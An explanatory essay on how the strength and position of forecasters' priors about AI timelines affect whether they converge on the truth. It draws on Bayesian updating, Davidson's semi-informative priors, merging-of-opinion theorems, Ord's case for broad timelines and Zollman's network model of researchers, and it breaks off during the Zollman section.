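# How strong and weak priors about AI timelines affect whether forecasters converge on the truth

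## AI timelines, priors and what counts as convergence

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence (AI) reaches a stated level of ability. Companies, governments and researchers use timelines to judge how soon they must be ready for machines that could do most human work. Published timelines differ by decades, even among people who know much the same facts, partly because those people started with different priors. A prior is the set of probabilities a person holds before a given body of evidence arrives. Some people drop their priors at the first surprise, while others need years of contrary evidence. Which response helps forecasters as a group reach the right answer depends on how fast evidence arrives and how often it is misleading.

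### Timelines and their milestones

Forecasters often quote a timeline as a single year, which leaves out how widely their probability is spread. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, by which he means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the pace of science and technology. But his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) instead summarises AI researchers' forecasts of human-level performance as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

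The date also depends on the milestone. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but sources define it differently. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) apply the term to systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The forecasting website Metaculus uses a four-part test. AI Impacts, a project that surveys published AI researchers, asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and, separately, about the full automation of labour. The remaining forecasts below come from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert opinion, and from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who forecast for a group called the AI Futures Project.

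| Milestone | What has to be true | Forecast | Forecasters and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | AI outdoes the best human programmers | About 25% for 2027 | AI 2027 project, 2025 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather keep only AI researchers than have the world's best human team with no AI | Likely during 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
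| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
| AGI on Metaculus | AI passes a four-part test that includes robotics | 50% by 2033 | Metaculus users, February 2026 |
| HLMI | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2047 | AI researchers, 2023 |
| Full automation of labour | For any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 | AI researchers, 2023 |

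Most of these rows differ in their forecasters and dates as well as their milestones, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a definition. The last two rows allow that comparison because they come from the same survey. Their medians are 69 years apart, which 80,000 Hours finds hard to explain, since an occupation is only a bundle of tasks. Sarma and colleagues note that framing the question differently can move estimates by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

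The date of automated coding also depends on how forecasters define it. By November 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the code entering the company's codebase. A forecaster who means "AI writes most of the code" can therefore say automated coding has already happened, while one who means "AI needs no human engineers" may say it hasn't. Two people who give different years may agree about what will happen, and no amount of evidence will bring their dates together until they notice that their definitions differ.

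### The position and the strength of a prior

Once people have agreed on a milestone, their priors can still differ in position (which answer the prior favours) and strength (how much evidence it takes to shift the prior).

The beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about an unknown rate, separates a prior's position from its strength. Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the share of ambitious AI milestones that developers meet within a year of their proposal. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each milestone met adds one to *a*, and each one missed adds one to *b*. Beta(1, 9) and Beta(10, 90) both have a mean of 10%, but the first carries the weight of 10 earlier observations and the second the weight of 100. If developers go on to meet half of the milestones, the first estimate will rise toward 50% much faster than the second.

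| Milestones observed, half of them met | Mean of Beta(1, 9) after updating | Mean of Beta(10, 90) after updating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 30% | 14% |
| 100 | 46% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 46% |

The stronger prior needs ten times the evidence to reach 30%. Both forecasters would eventually get there, and both would have said 10% if asked about the first milestone. A single published forecast therefore does not show how firmly its author holds it. The width of a timeline does not show this either. Ord spreads his probability over a century, but a person could hold a spread that wide loosely or firmly. The strength of a prior is visible only in how much the forecaster updates on new evidence.

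### One update in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the size of the move that a piece of evidence warrants. It is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under another.

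METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model gave a probability of under 4% to so large an acceleration by November. If a hypothetical rival model had given it 40%, and we take the first model's figure as 4%, the likelihood ratio would be 0.40/0.04, or 10, in the rival's favour. Someone who had thought the rival 10% likely to be the better model would start at odds of 1 to 9, multiply by 10, and end at 10 to 9, a probability of 53%.

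With only two hypotheses, a prior is a single number, so its position and strength can't vary separately. Someone who starts at 10% needs a likelihood ratio of 9 to reach even odds, and someone who starts at 1% needs 99. The beta priors can have the same position but different strengths because each spreads its probability over many possible rates.

### Agreement and accuracy

Convergence means that people's forecasts become more similar, whether or not they get closer to the truth. Correct convergence is convergence on the true hypothesis. The two are easy to confuse because people who have come to agree can seem to have learned something.

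Forecasters can converge with one another and still be less accurate than a group that stays divided. Suppose ten people forecast whether an AI system will pass a certain exam by December, and it does. Each person's Brier score is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the ten start anywhere from 10% to 60%, talk it over, and all settle on 10%, they have converged completely, but each gets a poor score of 0.81. If instead five say 90%, five say 10%, and nobody moves, the group has not converged at all, but five members score 0.01 and the group's average is 0.41, about half that of the group that agreed.

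People can also learn without converging. If one camp raises its probability of an event from 20% to 50%, another goes from 40% to 70%, and the event later happens, both moved in the right direction but stayed 20 points apart. Something like this may have happened with AGI. Forethought's essay describes both camps shortening their timelines since the release of ChatGPT, while substantial disagreement remains. Nobody can yet check whether that shared movement on AGI was towards the truth.

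Some philosophers would judge priors by the later beliefs they lead to. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) defends convergentist Bayesianism, which treats the convergence of a person's later beliefs to the truth as a basic norm, instead of deriving it from other rules about initial beliefs. For AI timelines, the speed of convergence has to count as well, because a forecaster who reaches the right view of AGI ten years after its arrival is too late to help anyone.

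### Why the evidence comes slowly

AGI will arrive at most once, and until it does, the only direct evidence about its timing is that it has not arrived. Forecasters can still use that evidence to update a prior. In a report published by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, Tom Davidson considers what chance of AGI by a given year would be reasonable before weighing evidence about how close researchers are. As Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* explains, Davidson models AI development as a series of trials, such as one per year, and multiplies the chances that each trial fails.

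Each year without AGI carries little information. Suppose one hypothesis gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year and another gives it 2%. A year without AGI has a probability of 0.90 on the first and 0.98 on the second, so it favours the second by a ratio of only 1.09. It would take about 27 such years to reach a ratio of 10, which a single surprising report supplied in the example above. One reader of *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, a version of the same explainer on the forum LessWrong, also objects to the trials themselves, commenting that nobody can pick out a clear-cut "first trial", let alone give it a sensible probability. That is a fair complaint about the model as a picture of research, but it doesn't make years without AGI any more informative.

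So forecasters look to interim indicators, which are more frequent but bear on AGI only indirectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to make six years' worth of progress in two. Specialists in AI forecasting put the chance at 20%. Superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, put it at 8%. Estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Relative to the superforecasters' 8%, that implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. On these numbers, the acceleration would still be improbable even if AI did outperform researchers on such projects.

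People also dispute what the indicators show. A sceptic might give a report like METR's estimate a 20% chance of appearing even if no real acceleration of that size has taken place, while assuming that a real one always gets reported. The report then has a probability of 52% under the rival model and 23% under the original one, so the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 2.2. If the sceptic and the trusting reader both start at 10% and apply Bayes' rule correctly, the sceptic ends at 20% and the trusting reader at 53%.

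Sarma and colleagues cite a METR trial in which experienced programmers using early-2025 AI tools took 19% longer to do their work but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since, but the trial shows that people's own reports of AI's effects can be wrong. More AI effort in research also does not guarantee more progress. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 17 of 25 researchers expected companies to keep their advanced systems for internal use, which would leave outsiders updating their forecasts on outdated evidence. Sarma and colleagues compare the field to a science that has no shared standards for what counts as evidence. If they are right, more data alone may not resolve the disagreement about timelines.

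### Scoring forecasts before AGI

Nobody can score a forecast of when AGI will arrive until people agree that it has, and they may not agree even after it arrives. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* that counts current systems as AGI, though he sets a higher bar. Forecasters can score smaller questions whose outcomes are known. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027. It could do so by 2024 at the latest. The superforecasters of the same year made forecasts about growth in the computing power used for training that have also turned out wrong.

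Early results from forecasting questions about AI are useful, but they tend to favor people who expected fast progress. This is because a question like "Will this happen by 2030?" can resolve before its deadline only if the answer is yes. A fair comparison has to wait until the deadlines pass or use questions whose deadlines have already passed.

A good record on interim questions also doesn't show whether a forecaster can judge the largest step, from interim progress to AGI. Two people may both correctly predict that AI will write most of a company's code by 2026, and so get the same score, but disagree about whether this will lead to AGI in 2030 or 2050. Sarma and colleagues add that skill on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to distant, vague ones, and that there is no empirical basis for deciding how to weigh AI expertise against forecasting expertise.

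The strength of a prior matters in this setting, as the two beta priors show. Suppose developers meet 10% of ambitious milestones in the long run but happen to meet three of the first five. The forecaster with Beta(1, 9) raises their estimate to 27%, while the one with Beta(10, 90) raises it only to 12%, which is much closer to the truth. Now suppose the true rate is 50% and five milestones fall due each year. The forecaster with the weaker prior reaches 30% in about two years, while the one with the stronger prior takes about twenty. Nobody can tell at the start which case they are in. A community, unlike a lone forecaster, must also consider that its stubborn members may keep testing an idea that everyone else has dropped. When does a strong prior protect a community from misleading early evidence, and when does it only delay learning?

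## Two groups with different priors watching the same slow evidence

In the simplest case, two groups use the same public evidence to judge between two hypotheses, Fast (AGI is near) and Slow (it is not). Suppose that Fast is true. Each month, both groups check whether an indicator of rapid progress has appeared, such as an AI system finishing a kind of project that no system had finished before. They agree that an indicator has a 60% chance of appearing if Fast is true and a 40% chance if Slow is true. They differ only in their priors. The moderate group starts at odds of 9 to 1 against Fast, and the sceptical group starts at 99 to 1.

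### How the two groups' odds move

Each group multiplies its odds on Fast by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, when an indicator appears, and by 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, when it doesn't. Because both groups multiply by the same number, the moderates' odds on Fast stay 11 times as high as the sceptics', however much evidence comes in.

Logarithms show how long the evidence takes to work. The natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio, measured in units called nats, can be added up from one observation to the next. If Fast is true, the average monthly check contributes

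0.6 × ln(1.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.67) ≈ 0.081 nats.

The moderates need ln(9), or 2.20 nats, of evidence to reach even odds, which takes about 27 checks. The sceptics need ln(99), or 4.60 nats, which takes about 57.

| Monthly checks, with average luck | Moderates' probability of Fast | Sceptics' probability of Fast | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 9 |
| 27 | 50% | 8% | 42 |
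| 42 | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| 57 | 92% | 51% | 41 |
| 100 | 99.7% | 97% | 3 |

The two groups' probabilities move apart before they eventually converge. The gap grows from 9 points to 54 over three and a half years, even though both groups are updating correctly and getting closer to the truth the whole time. An observer during that period might wrongly conclude that the evidence was polarising people.

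Even if Fast is true, there is a 17% chance that fewer than half of the first ten indicators appear. An extreme prior in favour of the right answer can protect a group from this kind of bad luck. If Fast is true, a group that starts at 9 to 1 in favour of it has about a 9% chance of ever falling to even odds or below, because the absent indicators would have to outnumber the present ones by six at some point, which has a probability of (2/3)⁶. For a group that starts at 99 to 1 in favour, the chance is under 1%. So moving from 9-to-1 to 99-to-1 odds protects a group against a bad run if it is right, but delays it by about 30 months if it is wrong. This is worthwhile only if people who hold 99-to-1 priors are right about 99 times in 100.

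All of this assumes that the indicators arrive whatever anyone believes, which fails when researchers test only the ideas they already favour.

### Years in which AGI does not arrive

The absence of AGI is also evidence, but it accumulates more slowly. Let Fast and Slow now stand for the earlier pair of yearly chances of AGI, 10% and 2%. Each year without AGI favours Slow by a ratio of 1.09, or 0.085 nats, so a group that starts at 9 to 1 in favour of Fast reaches even odds after about 26 such years, and a group that starts at 99 to 1 after about 54. One year without AGI carries nearly the same weight as one monthly indicator, but the indicators come twelve times as often, so they bring the 9 to 1 group to even odds in 27 months.

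Indicators can also favour either Fast or Slow, whereas a year without AGI always favours Slow. Even if Fast is true, this evidence counts against it every year until AGI arrives. The total can become large, since even a 10% yearly chance of AGI leaves a 6% probability that it won't arrive within 26 years.

The arrival of AGI would not do much to settle the argument either, because it is only five times as likely in a given year under Fast as under Slow. If AGI came in the tenth year, the nine uneventful years before it would already have cut the odds on Fast by more than half, and the full ten-year record would favour Fast by only 2.3 to 1. One arrival date is too little evidence to tell whether a forecaster had the right yearly chance or was lucky.

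### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used this kind of evidence to forecast AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learned each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that nobody had yet built AGI. He then asked what probability this person should assign to AGI by 2036.

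A traditional answer uses Laplace's rule of succession. The rule starts by treating every yearly chance of success from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and after *n* failures it gives the next trial a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. After 64 years of failure by 2020, it gives AGI a 1/66 chance in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. But it would also have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, which Davidson considered absurd for an ambitious project.

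He therefore replaced Laplace's starting point with two numbers that a forecaster can choose. The first-trial probability, 1/*N*, is the chance that the first year of effort succeeds. The number of virtual successes, *v*, controls how firmly the forecaster holds to that chance. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1/(*N* + *n*/*v*).

In the beta distribution terms used earlier, the first-trial probability is the prior's position, and *v* sets its strength for a given position. Davidson favoured a *v* of 0.5 to 1 and a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He based the probability range on reference classes, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, but he called the arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more.

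A forecaster who starts with one virtual success and a 1/300 chance of AGI in the first year of research lowers the yearly chance only to 1/364 after 64 years of failure. So people who had always expected AGI to be hard learned very little from its absence. Davidson concluded that anyone who put the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5% was relying mainly on a belief about its difficulty that predated the research, and could not cite the failures since then as support.

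His results depended heavily on what counts as a trial. With calendar years as trials, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4%. It rose to 8% when he counted growth in researchers' total working time, and to 15% when he counted growth in the computing power used for AI, because both were growing quickly and so produced many trials in the coming years. After weighting the versions and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

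Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, used these figures to set a burden of proof. In *AI Timelines*, he reasoned that the history of AI is short and investment is growing fast, so nobody should be too surprised if transformative AI comes soon. Epoch AI staff later compared Davidson's model with other forecasts and rated it the best of those that rely on base rates. Its median was later than 2100, whereas the median was 2039 among Metaculus users in October 2022 and 2043 for Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. Much of that gap exists because Davidson deliberately left out evidence of how capable AI systems had become.

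### When the yearly chance is rising

The formula also shows how prior strength affects forecasts when the only evidence is failure. The two priors from the earlier example, Beta(1, 9) and Beta(10, 90), both start with a 10% yearly chance, much higher than Davidson would allow, but the first has one virtual success and the second has ten. After 70 failures, about the number of years since 1956, the weaker prior gives a yearly chance of 1/(10 + 70), or 1.3%, and the stronger one gives 10/(100 + 70), or 5.9%. The chance of AGI over the following ten years is then 11% under the weaker prior and 45% under the stronger one.

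If the true yearly chance has been steady at around 1%, the weaker prior's estimate is now about right and the stronger one's is still far too high. But suppose the chance was 0.1% for the first 60 years and then rose by one percentage point a year, from 1% in year 61 to 10% in year 70. During that last decade the weaker prior's estimate falls from 1.4% to 1.3%, and the stronger one's from 6.3% to 5.9%, while the true chance rises tenfold. The stronger prior ends nearer to the truth, but only because it happened to start at 10% and moved slowly. A prior with ten virtual successes that started at 1% would have ended at 0.9%, further from the truth than the weaker prior.

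Neither forecaster can detect this mistake just from the fact that AGI hasn't arrived. The rising history gives a 53% probability of no AGI in 70 years, and a constant 1% annual chance gives 49%. The likelihood ratio is 1.08, so seven decades without AGI barely distinguish a view that puts next year's chance at 11% from one that puts it at 1%. To tell them apart, forecasters need other evidence, such as whether AI systems are getting better at the tasks that AGI would require.

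Davidson acknowledged that a constant chance of success is unrealistic. He defended it by comparing his model with others in which researchers must complete several steps in order, so that the chance of success starts very low and later rises. After a few decades the two kinds of model agreed to within a factor of two, because he was agnostic in the step-by-step models about how many steps remained. A forecaster who sees that researchers have recently completed several steps has no reason to stay agnostic.

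### What the merging theorem guarantees

The two groups in the example eventually agree because each gives some probability to both hypotheses. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result, which QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* sets out in full.

Let *P* and *Q* be two people's probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. Suppose *Q* gives zero probability to every event that *P* does, which means *Q* is absolutely continuous with respect to *P*. Then, according to *Q*, the largest difference between the two people's probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero with probability 1 as the data come in. If *P* also gives zero probability to every event that *Q* does, both people are certain that their opinions will merge.

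The theorem requires both people to see the same data and update by Bayes' rule, and their priors must satisfy the condition about zero probabilities. A prior of exactly zero can prevent agreement forever, while a 99-to-1 prior only delays it. For example, if one person is certain that indicators appear 60% of the time and another is certain that the rate is 40%, neither will ever change their mind, and their disagreement will stay as large as it can be.

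The theorem also puts no limit on how long merging takes. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic with a Beta(1, 8) prior and an optimist with a Beta(8, 1) prior, who watch 600 flips of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. (For a coin with one fixed bias, merging follows from a related result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.) The two forecasters' predictions for the next flip start 78 points apart and end about one point apart, but their views of the long run still differ noticeably. Their probabilities for the event they disagree about most differ by 23 points, down from 99. That difference shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of flips, so bringing it down to 5 points would take nearly 14,000 flips.

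Merging also depends on the data behaving as expected. For priors that a computer could calculate, *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) shows that a data stream guarantees a short-range form of merging among all sufficiently similar priors exactly when it obeys every computer-checkable statistical law built into a prior.

### Disagreement about what the signals mean

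Blackwell and Dubins showed that, under certain conditions, people come to agree about future observations. People who argue about AI timelines want to know what those observations imply about when advanced AI will arrive. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that people can agree about future observations but permanently disagree about what they imply, even when they all see the same signals and meet Blackwell and Dubins's conditions.

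Their central example carries over to the AI indicators. Ana thinks indicators appear very close to 60% of the time if Fast is true and 40% if Slow is. Ben thinks the figures are very close to 62% and 38%. Each also allows a tiny chance that the indicators carry no information, in which case every frequency is equally likely. Suppose indicators go on appearing 60% of the time for a very long time. Ana sees what she expected under Fast and becomes almost certain of it. Ben eventually has too much data to attribute the difference between 60% and 62% to chance, so he concludes that the indicators never carried any information and returns to his prior. If Ana began with a one-third probability of Fast and Ben with two-thirds, Ana ends near 100% and Ben is back at 67%. Both expect 60% of future indicators to appear, but they disagree about whether that is evidence for Fast.

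Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, for any standard model in which people are sure how to read the signals, adding some vanishingly small doubt is enough to leave a lasting disagreement. Before the data arrive, each person can be nearly certain that they will learn the truth and that the other person won't.

Whether agreement breaks down depends on the shape of people's doubts. It breaks down when very surprising frequencies keep a fairly substantial probability, as in a Pareto distribution, but survives when that probability falls quickly, as in a normal distribution. Any breakdown also takes a great deal of data to appear. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when the doubts are small, the two people's beliefs come close together and stay close for long periods before they separate. Ana and Ben would need thousands of indicators to tell 60% from 62% with any confidence, and nobody forecasting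 AGI will have that many. So when forecasters' interpretations differ only slightly, the long period of agreement matters more to them than the eventual separation.

Large differences, however, can keep people apart from the beginning. Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, finds that disagreement persists despite abundant public information when people disagree about how biased that information is. Acemoglu and colleagues give an example of a signal whose meaning reverses. Radioactive residue at three sites suggests a secret weapons programme, but residue everywhere in the country suggests faulty detectors. Someone who sees AI systems pass every test may similarly decide that the tests are too easy.

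Other theorists have found that shared evidence can push rational people further apart. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, by Nielsen and Stewart, shows that this can happen even with an endless stream of evidence. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) shows that public information can drive Bayesians towards opposite extremes on several issues at once, although Bayesian updating rules out some stronger kinds of polarisation. These results establish only that such divergence is possible. The near-term predictions of people with short and long timelines can help to show whether the two groups actually interpret the same events differently.

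### Belot's objection and the replies

Philosophers have often used convergence theorems to argue that the choice of prior matters little in the long run. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, thinks the theorems are an embarrassment for Bayesians instead. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

Suppose a person sees an endless string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether it will eventually settle into a repeating pattern, which no finite stretch of digits can decide. Belot calls the person's prior open-minded if, whatever has come so far, some further digits would raise the probability they assign to a pattern to at least one half and others would lower it below one half. An adversary can keep such a person from ever settling on an answer by showing digits from a repeating string until the person leans towards a pattern, switching to a non-repeating string until they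 lean away, and alternating forever.

Belot proves that, for an open-minded prior, strings that cause endless switching are typical in a precise topological sense, because the remaining strings form a negligibly small set. Yet the person's own prior gives a total probability of zero to the strings on which they would fail. A Bayesian must therefore be certain of success even though failure is typical in this topological sense.

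Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, replies that this certainty depends on an optional assumption called countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events must add up to the probability that one of them happens. Bayesians who reject this rule can doubt that they will converge. *Deceptive Credences* (2021) argues in response that such beliefs can have a positive probability of deceiving the person who holds them, which makes "modest" a poor description of them.

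The mathematics of this option is still unsettled. In 2021 Michael Nielsen published a theorem stating exactly when a strong form of convergence survives without countable additivity. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) gives a case that meets both of his conditions but lacks that form of convergence. In this case, errors fall below any fixed threshold outside a small set of exceptions, but no single small set works for every threshold.

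The philosopher Simon Huttegger offers a reply to Belot that is more useful for timelines. In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), he argues that most of Belot's worry disappears if convergence means learning from a large but finite number of observations. A finite amount of data will settle whether AGI arrives by 2040, though not the question about the repeating string. But speed becomes a problem again, because nothing in the finite setting guarantees that a forecaster will learn the truth in time to act.

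### Ord's case for broad timelines

When evidence arrives slowly and its meaning is disputed, forecasters can avoid committing to either side. In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His main reason is that well-informed people continue to disagree. Someone who holds a narrow range of dates must think it very unlikely that some of their peers see things more clearly, though this is true about half the time. These peers also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all the evidence they bring.

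Ord's other reason is that many of the experts are very unsure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, is one of the best-known advocates of short timelines. Ord cites Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028 but has a median of 2030, and its 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a smart policymaker who understood that distribution would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. He thinks this is a better summary than "four years", which people would hear as a range of three to five. He also worries that if a widely quoted year passes uneventfully, the public will dismiss everyone who mentioned it.

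The two-group example shows roughly how much evidence a forecaster with a broad prior needs compared with one who starts out confident. Someone who starts at even odds reaches 90% confidence in the true hypothesis after about 27 indicators, whichever hypothesis that is. Someone who starts at 9 to 1 on the wrong side needs about 54, and someone who starts at 9 to 1 on the right side needs none. Starting with a broad prior seems sensible when nobody can tell which side is right, because the forecaster avoids the longest delays, though they give up the chance of being right from the outset.

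There are good replies to Ord, however. A peer sees more clearly half the time only if the two people are equally reliable, and some forecasters have better records than others on questions that have resolved. If every expert defers by widening their forecast to take in everyone else's, the published forecasts will grow more alike although nobody has learned anything new about AI, and outsiders will find it harder to see what each expert thinks independently. Experts can reduce this problem by publishing the view they held before deferring. A person can also accept a broad forecast but still plan mainly for early dates, on the grounds that an early arrival would be more dangerous and leave less time to prepare. Ord recommends that governments hedge toward early dates, though he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be overdoing it.

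### Hanson's warning about priors that block change

Breadth also guards against a particular kind of strong prior. In *Beware Change-Blocking Priors*, the economist Robin Hanson examines the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. People sometimes use it to make a correct Bayesian point, that a claim with a very low prior needs a large likelihood ratio to overcome it. At other times they call a claim extraordinary because it would have big consequences if true. Hanson objects that big consequences don't make a claim improbable. He lists continental drift, the bacteria that cause ulcers and human-level AI among the ideas people have resisted this way.

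He suggests that a group whose funding or status depends on a belief has reason to demand more evidence against it the more the group stands to lose. Allied groups can then enforce that standard by excluding people who explore the alternative. In the two-group example, if the odds against Fast are raised from 9 to 1 to 99 to 1 purely because AGI would change so much, it takes about 30 more indicators to reach even odds. If the indicators come monthly, that is a delay of two and a half years for a reason unrelated to whether Fast is true.

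In the best reply to Hanson's post, a reader argues that a higher standard is reasonable when someone would gain a lot from a piece of evidence being accepted, because that person has more reason to fake it or report it selectively. Hanson accepts that people who want big changes have stronger incentives to fake evidence. The point clearly applies to AI companies, which profit when investors expect rapid progress.

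But forecasters should account for this concern in the likelihood ratio and leave the prior unchanged. Suppose companies would announce an indicator half the time regardless of the facts, and otherwise report honestly. The chance of an announcement is then 80% under Fast and 70% under Slow, and the average evidence per announcement drops from 0.081 nats to 0.026. The moderates now need about 85 announcements to reach even odds, up from 27. That is a bigger delay than the change-blocking prior caused, but it applies only to sources with something to gain. The moderates would still give full weight to trustworthy measurements from other sources, whereas people with a change-blocking prior resist those too.

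Karnofsky addresses a more general scepticism, which he admits to having felt. Sceptics of this kind think that talk of living in the most important century sounds like self-delusion, that the people who discuss it form a small and insular group, and that everyone else should wait until a mature field of experts reaches a consensus. Karnofsky agrees that the group is small and insular, but he would rather run some risk of fooling himself than wait for a consensus. He argues that there may be no time to wait, and that people who always insist on a consensus will never be among the first to notice something important.

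His argument is a good case against refusing to look at the evidence, but it does not show how strong that evidence is. Insularity can weaken it, because people who talk mostly to each other tend to repeat the same observations. Ten independent reports with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would multiply the odds on Fast by about 58, but if all ten people are passing on one report, the odds should be multiplied by only 1.5.

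## Zollman's model of researchers who choose what to test

The moderates and the sceptics in the two-group example saw the same indicators whatever they believed. Researchers have more control over their evidence, because they learn about a method mainly by working on it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman published a model of this situation in 2010. In his model, a community that gives up on a good method also stops collecting the evidence that would reveal the mistake. Strong priors can sometimes prevent this.

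Zollman's historical example is research on peptic ulcers. By the early twentieth century doctors had two explanations, bacteria and excess stomach acid, with some evidence for each. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living there, and concluded that earlier sightings came from contamination. But he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Most researchers dropped the bacterial explanation and worked on reducing acid, so few ran experiments that could have exposed the error. Robin Warren observed the bacterium in a human stomach in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that it is the main cause of ulcers.

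Zollman thinks the trouble was that nearly all the researchers trusted a large and apparently careful study at once. He doesn't blame them individually, because they had good reason to trust it.

### How the model works

Zollman treats the choice of method as a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces two slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. The gambler can learn about a machine only by playing it. Here the machines represent two research methods, one that succeeds in 50% of trials and one that succeeds in 49.9%.

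Each researcher starts with a beta prior for each method. Zollman draws both parameters at random between 0 and 4, so a prior never carries more weight than eight observations. Every round then has four steps:

1. Each researcher picks the method they currently expect to succeed more often.
2. They run 1,000 trials of that method and count the successes.
3. They see their own count and those of their neighbours in a communication network.
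4. They update their beta distributions on all of these results.

The simulation stops after 10,000 rounds. Zollman counts it as a success only if every researcher then favours the better method.

The researchers never test a method they think is worse just to learn more about it. Zollman considers this realistic because science rewards current successes and each researcher would rather leave the exploring to someone else.

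He compares three networks. In a complete network everyone sees everyone's results. In a cycle the researchers form a ring, and each sees only the results of the two people beside them. A wheel is a cycle with one extra person at the centre, who exchanges results with everybody.

Misleading results are very common in this model. When one researcher tests each method 1,000 times, the worse method records more successes about 47% of the time. A researcher would need around two million trials of each method for the difference in success rates to be twice its standard error.

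### Why sharing everything can hurt

With weak priors, researchers in the cycle reach the right answer most often, followed by those in the wheel and then those in the complete network. Zollman also checked every possible network of up to six people and found that those with more connections did worse on average. In a simpler version of the model with ten researchers, switching from the complete network to the cycle raises the chance of success from 89% to 97%.

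In the complete network, one unlucky round can make everyone abandon the better method. Suppose three of seven researchers start with the better method and four with the worse one. In the first round, the better method succeeds in only 48.5% of its 3,000 trials, and a result this low happens about one time in 20. The worse method performs as expected, at 49.9%. Everyone sees all 7,000 results, which outweigh priors worth eight observations or fewer, so all seven now favour the worse method. From then on nobody tests the better one, and everyone's estimate of it stays at about 48.5%. They would return to it only if the worse method's overall success rate fell below that. The chance of this in the next round is roughly 1 in 10,000, and it shrinks as more results come in.

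In a cycle, only three people see any one researcher's results. A bad batch of results may lead those three to abandon the better method, but others keep testing it, and their results can eventually lead those who left to return.

In the simpler version of Zollman's model, one method has a known success rate, so using it teaches a researcher nothing. A researcher working alone who loses confidence in the other method stops testing it and never finds out that it was better. This failure cannot happen in the two-group example, where a group misled by a bad run would recover because the indicators kept coming.

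### What strong priors change

If the community fails because people change their minds too quickly, making them more stubborn might help. Zollman cites Karl Popper, who wrote in 1975 that "a limited amount of dogmatism is necessary for progress". Popper argued that we can find out how good rival theories are only if people tenaciously defend the old ones against them.

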